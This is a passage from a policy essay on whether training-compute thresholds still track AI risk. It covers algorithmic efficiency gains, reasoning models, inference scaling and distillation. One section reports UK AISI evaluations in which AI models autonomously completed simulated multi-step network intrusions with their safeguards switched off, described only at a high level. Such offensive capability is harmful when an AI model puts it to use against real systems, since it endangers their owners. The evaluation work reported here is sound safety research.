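The estimates also rest on limited data. Companies often keep their compute secret, so the trend lines are fitted to a handful of uncertain points, and Ho found that some fits of this type imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author accepted that poor compute data was a weakness, but said that the capability levels without the doubtful models still gave falls of 16- to 26-fold. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates somewhat, but not by much, since the models' improvement carries over to other tasks to some extent.

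Agreement between studies can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of progress, all of them 3- or 4-fold a year. Two are for the efficiency of training and the third is for the efficiency of running a finished model, so the match is largely a coincidence.

A yearly average can hide sudden jumps, and these estimates are too uncertain to rule them out. If ordinary progress is threefold in a year and a single discovery multiplies that by ten, the year's total is 30-fold, which is still within Ho's interval of 2 to 50.

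### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions in language models to find out where the gains came from. They began with a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over a pre-2017 model, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

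That is far short of 22,000-fold, so they next asked whether some inventions help more in larger training runs. They compared LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM, the older design, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models, relates every token directly to the others. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which takes more compute. Its scaling curve was steeper, so its advantage grew with compute.

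Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

- The change from LSTMs to Transformers was worth a factor of 352.
- The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found was worth a factor of 3.7.
- All the other inventions they counted were worth a factor of 2.6 together.

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and the Transformer and the better balance together account for 88 percent. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many minor inventions could explain the rest. Even if the rest came entirely from small steps, the two large changes would make up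 a little over 70 percent of the 22,000-fold gain, again measured in orders of magnitude.

This is evidence against the idea that efficiency comes from many small improvements. A factor of 2.6 over eleven years is about 9 percent a year. Including the unexplained factor of 6.5 raises that to 29 percent a year, still far below threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth", with long stretches of refinement between rare changes of design.

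The Transformer would have counted as a break under the definition in the previous section. At 2017 compute levels, it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, which equals about four years of progress at the historical rate of threefold a year. The jump caused regulators no trouble because no law used a compute threshold then and language models could do little harm, but a similar jump today would cause trouble.

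The results from Gundlach and colleagues much more strongly support the claim that the biggest spenders benefit too. Pilz and colleagues assumed that an improvement multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If the gains grow with scale, the largest developers benefit more from a new method than others do, and capability rises more steeply with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from cheaper hardware. For a typical notable model of 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain from algorithms, about 170 times the gain for the tiny run.

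This also affects the forecasts of when a dangerous model might need only a single chip. Those forecasts divide the required compute by the same factor every year, starting from 10^26 FLOP. If new methods help less in small runs, the requirement should fall more slowly as it shrinks.

The evidence has serious limits. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. As Ho points out, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in steepness can produce large errors in the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in steepness by 25 percent in both directions, and the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that tuning LSTMs more carefully at every size might narrow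 the gap. They also measured loss rather than useful skills, and included inventions only up to 2023, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which inventions that help only at larger scale cannot easily explain. He thinks better data is a more natural explanation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, looks fairly similar to it in design, yet an efficiency gain of 10-fold a year would make it about a million times as efficient. Much of that difference could come from companies filtering their text, generating synthetic examples and paying specialists to write new ones.

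A small experiment from September 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared two changes made since 2019. One was the move from GPT-2's model design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The other was the move from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. The better data brought most of the improvement, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

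If data is the main source of efficiency gains, progress in many small steps becomes somewhat more plausible again, since companies collect and clean text continuously. But data can also improve in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues mention one collection whose creators claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

### How much of the case for slow change holds up

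The premise about scaling laws holds for the slope but doesn't settle the level. The premise that progress comes in small steps doesn't hold for model design between 2012 and 2023, and nobody has yet tested it properly for data or post-training.

The claim that new methods need time to mature is only partly right. After the Transformer appeared, developers took about five years to learn how to divide compute between model size and training data, and its advantage kept growing as training runs did. But a large part of the gain was there from the beginning. The next such invention may also come with little warning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could look mediocre, or even harmful, in small experiments and show its benefits only at full scale.

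That same difficulty helps the leading developers, because the decisive test requires a great deal of compute. The premise about the biggest spenders is therefore the best of the four reasons to trust Heim and Koessler's forecast, but it supports only part of the forecast. Compute may well still indicate which developers to watch, even if a single invention makes a legal compute threshold obsolete within months.

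## What could break the link suddenly?

Heim and Koessler forecast slow change partly in reply to Hooker (2024), who thought the link was already failing. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that the thresholds in force would probably fail to reduce risk.

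Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker also followed a public leaderboard of language models for two years. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily score rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent.

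These comparisons measure size in parameters, though, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. Qwen3-8B used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP because its developer trained it on so much text. A model with 180 billion parameters would use the same amount after only 1.6 trillion tokens. The gap between Hooker's small and large models would therefore shrink somewhat if she had measured it in FLOP. Her small winners are also newer than the large models they beat, so better methods may explain their wins, and compute may still rank models from the same year.

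Hooker also points to gains that need little or no extra training. Developers can let a model search documents before it answers, give it tools, or have it write several answers and keep the best. Search gives a model up-to-date knowledge, which she thinks matters especially for biological and cyber risks. A FLOP count doesn't reflect any of these gains, and rating risk by FLOP makes two models with the same count look equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

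Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only select models for a closer look, and the precautions a developer must take should then depend on the results of capability tests. As mentioned earlier, they expect that gains made outside training won't let a model overtake others trained with far more compute. That is reasonable as long as the developers of large models use the same tools. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since Hooker would keep compute as one part of a broader index of risk.

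Most of her evidence shows the link weakening quickly, but not all at once. A regulator has time to react to a leaderboard score that doubles over two years. Her argument about new model designs is different, because a new design could change the link suddenly.

### An invention that changes what compute buys

Hooker argues that a new model design can "render any compute threshold that is set irrelevant". She doubts that any forecast of scaling made before 2012 still held once researchers adopted convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The Transformer had a similar effect on language models after 2017.

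Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as compute-efficient as the older LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. If an invention brought the same gain today, a developer could match a current 10^25 FLOP model with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost would fall from $7 million to about $91,000. A threshold at 10^25 FLOP would then miss many developers who could build such a model, and lawmakers would have had no time to adjust it.

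The link could also break suddenly without a new design, if developers corrected a mistake in how they train models. Nobody knows how many such mistakes remain. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been training models on too little data, which they could fix in their next training run without new chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction was worth about 14 months of progress at a rate of threefold a year.

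Hooker gives a technical reason to expect another large invention. Current training shows a model every example about equally often and minimises its average error, so rare facts get little weight. Small models already learn the common patterns well, and much of the benefit of a very large model comes from learning the rare ones. This makes scaling an inefficient way to learn a small part of the data. A method that learned rare facts efficiently might let a much smaller model do the same work. This is a good argument that training can be improved, but it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

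The historical record is little help in predicting when a sudden break might come. Gundlach and colleagues found only one change as large as the Transformer in language models between 2012 and 2023. If such changes arrived at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one during a two-year review period would be 18 percent. A single event is far too little to establish that rate, but the calculation shows that even a rare invention can be a serious risk for a rule that lawmakers revise slowly.

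The best objection, which follows from Pilz and colleagues' argument, is that if the largest companies adopt a new design as quickly as everyone else, the models trained with the most compute will still be the riskiest, and lawmakers will only have to change the compute threshold. It would be worse if a small company discovered a new design and kept it secret, because a regulator might not learn of the company's models until after their release.

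### Abilities that appear all at once

A model can also become dangerous suddenly while its prediction error falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with the objection about all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a sum only if all five digits of the answer are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores improved steadily with model size.

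Both sides can accept that complete success arrives suddenly. They disagree about whether anyone could have predicted it, and the evidence so far is mixed. Hooker notes that code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have scaled erratically. Researchers often fit such curves to fewer than 100 models, so a good fit may not mean much.

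The Last Ones, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI measures both how many steps an AI model completes and whether it finishes the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

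As with the ten-step attack described earlier, a small gain at each step can have this effect. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step would finish 30 percent of its attempts, and one with a 98.4 percent chance would finish 60 percent. The real steps are probably not equally hard. If they were equally hard and independent, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps before its first failure, should have finished about one attempt in five, but it finished none of ten.

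AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. It also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version was stronger, and it came without the release of a new model.

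These results partly support Schaeffer and colleagues. No model completed the attack before Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the steps on average. But AISI also saw an unexpected rise in time horizon, a measure with no all-or-nothing goal. A model's time horizon is the length of cyber task, in human working time, that it completes with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

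AISI could not tell whether the two models marked an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks took human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that those two OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

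Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and the median time at 15.4 hours. It also cautions that the network was small, had no human defenders and used no cloud services. A router mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

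Zero Energy had a single goal, to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so the change from no successes to success every time is weak evidence of how much the models' underlying skill had grown. It is more worrying that AISI misjudged how long its test would last, even though it often tests models before release and had tracked partial progress in cyberattacks for years.

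None of this shows that training compute no longer predicts which models are riskier. AISI compares models by skill, not by training compute, and the models that made these jumps may also have had the largest training runs.

### AI systems that do the research

Efficiency gains have so far depended on human researchers. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress "through inference alone", without another large training run. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a copy can run on just a few. Once a company has trained one model that can do AI research well, it could put thousands of copies to work on better methods. Those methods would produce models that are better at research, which might speed up the work again.

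If research speeds up by a factor of s, a yearly efficiency gain of g becomes g^s. The table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall, starting from a threefold yearly gain.

| Pace of research | Fall in two months | Fall in one year | Fall in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.2-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Twice as fast | 1.4-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Five times as fast | 2.5-fold | 243-fold | 59,000-fold |

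A regulator who checked the threshold every two months would notice a fivefold speed-up and could respond to it, but one who needed two years would find the threshold useless, even though no single discovery had caused the change.

The cyber results of 2026 are some evidence that progress is speeding up. In December AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no sign that the acceleration would slow. OpenAI has said that its loss curve steepened in 2026, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that much of the year's progress came more from better methods than from larger runs. The models also solved Zero Energy with skills that AI research needs. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which models had not done on any earlier AISI network.

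Trends in software look steadier. METR, a non-profit, measures AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the software tasks they can complete. AISI found that these horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. If AI systems were already greatly speeding up their own development, the trend would probably show a clearer change, although the effect might take time to reach finished models.

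Faster progress would not prove that AI systems had caused it, either, because companies may have used more compute, hired more people or collected better data. Finding a password hash is also an easier research problem than improving a language model, because the attacker knows at once whether an idea has worked.

The strongest objection to this route is that AI researchers might think very quickly but still have to wait for experiments. If training runs take up half the time of a typical project, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. If the runs take up a fifth of the time, the limit is fivefold. Training runs may take up a large share of the time for the inventions that matter most, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some show their full benefit only at scale. But AI systems might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which this calculation leaves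 out.

The 2026 evidence therefore makes faster drift more plausible, but it doesn't show that AI-run research is the cause. Testing that would require knowing how much compute each new method saves and how much of the work to develop it was done by AI systems.

### Copies and smaller students

If a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters) or a thief steals them, new users can gain a dangerous capability without another large training run. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

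Copying a model doesn't change how models rank by compute, as the previous section explained. But a compute threshold identifies the company that trained the model, and the people who now control dangerous copies may never have trained a model themselves. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, partly because no one can verify that every copy has been deleted.

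New owners can also train a copied model further. Suppose the original took 10^26 FLOP and a second company uses 1 percent as much compute to train it further. That run is 10^24 FLOP, well below both main thresholds, yet the result may be more dangerous than the original. Hooker warns that regulators will find it hard to add up the compute when several developers work on a model one after another.

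Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model, also spreads capability. Hooker gives Aya 23 as an example, and it is also one of the small models that beat larger ones in her comparisons. Its success is weaker evidence against the value of compute than it first appears, because someone had to train its teacher.

A teacher model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on that text adds about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total is still less than a tenth of its 10^25 threshold. The student could be much more capable than other models with the same compute total, so widespread distillation would make training compute a less reliable predictor of risk.

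This is the least speculative route, because companies already publish weights and distil models. Its main limitation is that copying and distillation both depend on an earlier large run. A compute threshold lets the regulator act then, for instance by requiring the developer to test the model and protect its weights. Running a model at a dangerous scale may also take a large cluster, which Barnett thinks governments could monitor. The threshold can still fail suddenly this way, but mainly if the original developer was outside the regulator's reach or the precautions didn't work.

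### How often do technologies jump?

Past technologies might offer a base rate for such breaks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it would be 95 years ahead of schedule.

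In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts looked for large, robust jumps in 38 trends. It called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Ten events produced jumps that met both conditions, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump, and the average rate of these jumps was about 0.1 percent per trend per year.

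The 32 percent is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes its cases as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, uses a separate sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. If a third of these met AI Impacts' stricter standard, which is the post's guess, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

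The larger problem is that AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. If AI efficiency improves threefold a year, a hundred-year jump would be a factor of about 5 × 10^47, which no invention could plausibly deliver. Even a ten-year jump, the smallest AI Impacts counted, would be a factor of 59,000. The Transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels equals only about four years of progress, so it would not have counted, even though it would have made a compute threshold ineffective.

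For the same reason, it is only slightly reassuring that AI Impacts found no jumps of more than ten years in its two AI trends, image recognition and chess. Grace mentions that AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend, and that chess programs were four years ahead of theirs in 2008. AI moves so fast that a jump of a few years can be a break, so a regulator can't use the study's count to estimate how likely a break is.

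Its individual cases are more useful. The first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly about as fast as the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909, but it could not cross the Atlantic. Aircraft then improved in speed and range, and the first to cross without a stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ship. The record for crossing speed jumped because steady progress had passed a threshold in range, much as steady progress through the steps of a cyberattack eventually produces a complete one. Grace thinks that people who had followed the trends in rocketry could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles.

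She also found that jumps were far more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other kinds of trend (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). If AI is similar, a specific dangerous skill is more likely to jump than a broad capability score.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the trends that rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a regulator who lowered a threshold after a break and then went back to the old review schedule would soon have an outdated threshold again.

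## Did models that think longer before answering break the link?

The best recent test of whether the link can break came in late 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released their own within six months. As in many of the older technologies that Grace studied, a jump came with a faster rate of progress. Capability at a given amount of training compute rose quickly enough to make a fixed threshold outdated, and compute became a less reliable guide to which models were the most capable.

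### How a reasoning model works

A developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so the model becomes more likely to reason that way again. Over many rounds, it learns to split a problem into steps, catch its own mistakes and try another approach.

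In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives the example of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It solved 10 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. This training used only a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

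A reasoning model's capability therefore depends on pre-training, post-training and inference compute. Only the first two count as training compute, and pre-training used to make up nearly all of it. According to the joint article, its share was 90 to 99 percent when the EU drafted the AI Act. At 99 percent, increasing post-training compute fivefold would raise the total by only 4 percent.

OpenAI probably made o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, although it has not confirmed this. The added training likely took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. When o1 thought at length, it scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. On a set of hard school mathematics problems, o1 scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50 percent. Using 10 percent more compute for pre-training instead would have achieved almost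 nothing, since that is an increase of only 0.04 orders of magnitude.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI converted such improvements into compute-equivalent gains. It fitted a curve from pre-training compute to test scores within one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match the reasoning model. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9-fold. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold.

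A tenfold gain is rare. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and "every once in a while" 10-fold. Epoch AI's researchers think reasoning may have been a bigger gain than the Transformer on the tests they used. That is hard to reconcile with the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, but they measured loss instead of test scores.

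The gain was also uneven. About 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning helped most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Hacking may be among the skills that benefit most, because a cyberattack either works or fails.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can answer with or without extended thinking, provides a rough breakdown of the gain. Epoch AI attributes about half to the training and half to the longer thinking. If the total gain is tenfold and the halves multiply, each is about 3.2-fold. The gain from training is present from release, while the gain from longer thinking depends on how much compute someone spends on each answer.

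### Buying capability at the time of use

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this shift could undermine training-compute thresholds in two ways. The simpler one is that a user can buy capability when running the model. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggests a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

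A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), even though its training compute would be below both of the main legal thresholds.

How much compute longer thinking takes depends on how many answers someone needs. In Ord's round numbers, a model of GPT-4's class has 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and answers of about 1,000 tokens. Training it takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. One answer with 10,000 times the usual thinking takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a three-millionth as much. But ten billion such answers would take more than 3,000 times as much compute as training did. The threat therefore comes first from people who need only a few very good answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the argument, gives the example of someone seeking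 information about chemical or biological weapons.

Ord accepts that extra thinking often stops helping after a certain point. But he notes that companies keep pushing that point back, and that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

His conclusion became milder during the year. In February he wrote that heavy use of inference would "derail" governance by compute thresholds, and in October he wrote that it would "complicate" such governance. He now says that regulators need not abandon the thresholds, because large models benefit from longer thinking too and the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. This applies Pilz and colleagues' argument to inference, and it works if everyone can afford the same amount of thinking. But a well-funded user of a small model could still overtake an ordinary user of a large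 one.

### What benchmark runs show about the exchange

Researchers had studied the trade-off between training and inference compute before reasoning models existed. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared several techniques and estimated that a developer could use about one order of magnitude less compute in training by using one to two orders of magnitude more at inference.

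*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked the estimate against newer models. Barnett supervised the work, a fellowship project with MIRI's governance team that doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. The paper combines test results from Artificial Analysis, which include the number of tokens each model produced, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by training compute and number of tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

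Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order less training. That would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both 1.16 and 1.4 fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

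| Basis of the estimate | Extra inference that replaces tenfold training compute |
|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10- to 100-fold |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as reported | 25-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Epoch AI's estimates | 100- to 400-fold |

The last row is the roughest estimate. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, for a gain of about 3.2-fold. The row is based on the assumption that a second such increase in tokens would bring the same gain.

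Token counts also overstate how much computation small models need to run. In compute-optimal training, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third of the operations. If the smaller model generates 14 times as many tokens as the larger one, it uses only about 4.5 times as much computation.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks the results weaken Ord's first argument, but the two agree almost exactly on how much extra thinking is needed to make up for less training compute. They disagree about how far this substitution can go. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose more slowly as models used more tokens, and eventually levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any number of tokens. If small models reach a ceiling, no amount of thinking will bring a model trained with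 10^24 FLOP up to the level of one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

The evidence for such a ceiling is weaker than it looks. No score can exceed 100 percent, so any test will show diminishing returns as models approach that limit. The runs with few and many tokens also come from different models, so the curves don't show how a single model's score would change with more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis leaves out one important method, which is to have a model make many attempts and keep the best. On most of the tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked has also grown over time.

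Models with more training compute could have an advantage partly because they are newer and benefit from better methods. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, avoids this problem. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, and it scored higher at every level of thinking. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from a given increase in thinking. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. These results fit a broader pattern in the data, in which longer thinking helps the larger model most on the hardest tasks.

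That pattern is reassuring for regulators because the most dangerous tasks are probably hard. But it comes from one pair of models, and most of the tests cover science, mathematics and programming.

More people will be able to use models that think for longer as the supply of chips grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, in about two years the industry could give every current user 25 times as much thinking.

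### Training the next model on the last one's reasoning

Ord also argues that developers can use long reasoning inside the company to train more capable models. A developer can let a model think at length, keep its best answers and train a new model of the same size to give those answers straight away. The new model is more capable without needing to think for longer. The developer can then let the new model think at length and repeat the process, which researchers call iterated distillation and amplification.

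DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search had found. After 36 hours the system was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without the search, the final network was rated only 3,055. The repeated training had given the network the skill of a human professional, but the system's superhuman play still depended on inference compute.

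Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike much of the work people give language models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no company seemed to have made the method work for language models, and that this should make people more cautious about it.

Ruiloba Portilla's evidence on this argument is circumstantial. Models have shrunk by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would minimise loss for their training compute. The cost of running a model through Artificial Analysis's set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year at the median capability level. The weighted average is about 32,000-fold, but it drops to 27-fold without one level that the very expensive o1 distorts. Small, cheap models make it easier to generate huge amounts of reasoning for training. But companies would build them anyway to save money on serving customers, so these trends are only weak evidence of whether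 anyone is running the loop.

There is better evidence for a single round. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Phi-4 scored 131 on Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-4o scored 129. The difference is well within the margin of error, but phi-4 at least roughly matched GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that ten such rounds would keep producing gains.

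This route would weaken the link less than the first if regulators counted all the compute. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such training data, but the 2023 US executive order did not. Ord adds that the Act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could go through many rounds before any outsider knew.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

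OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 138 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 150. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order, as ranking by pre-training loss did with GPT-4.5 and o3 in Kaplan's comparison.

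Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning methods, OpenAI could match that performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, cutting the total cost about ninefold. OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic.

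These estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rule based on a company's total research compute would therefore probably not have missed the progress from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, because post-training would not use so little compute for long. According to the joint article with Google DeepMind's writers, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If post-training compute starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about ten months. From then on, tripling post-training compute at least doubles total training compute, so a compute threshold captures the increase.

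xAI may already have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. It reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which Ord puts at roughly 10^26 FLOP. Ord sees no significant improvement from this and suspects that reinforcement learning is very inefficient at that scale. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4 scored almost eight points more than Grok 3, which seems significant, but no more than o3, which had come out three months earlier.

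### What moved, and how fast

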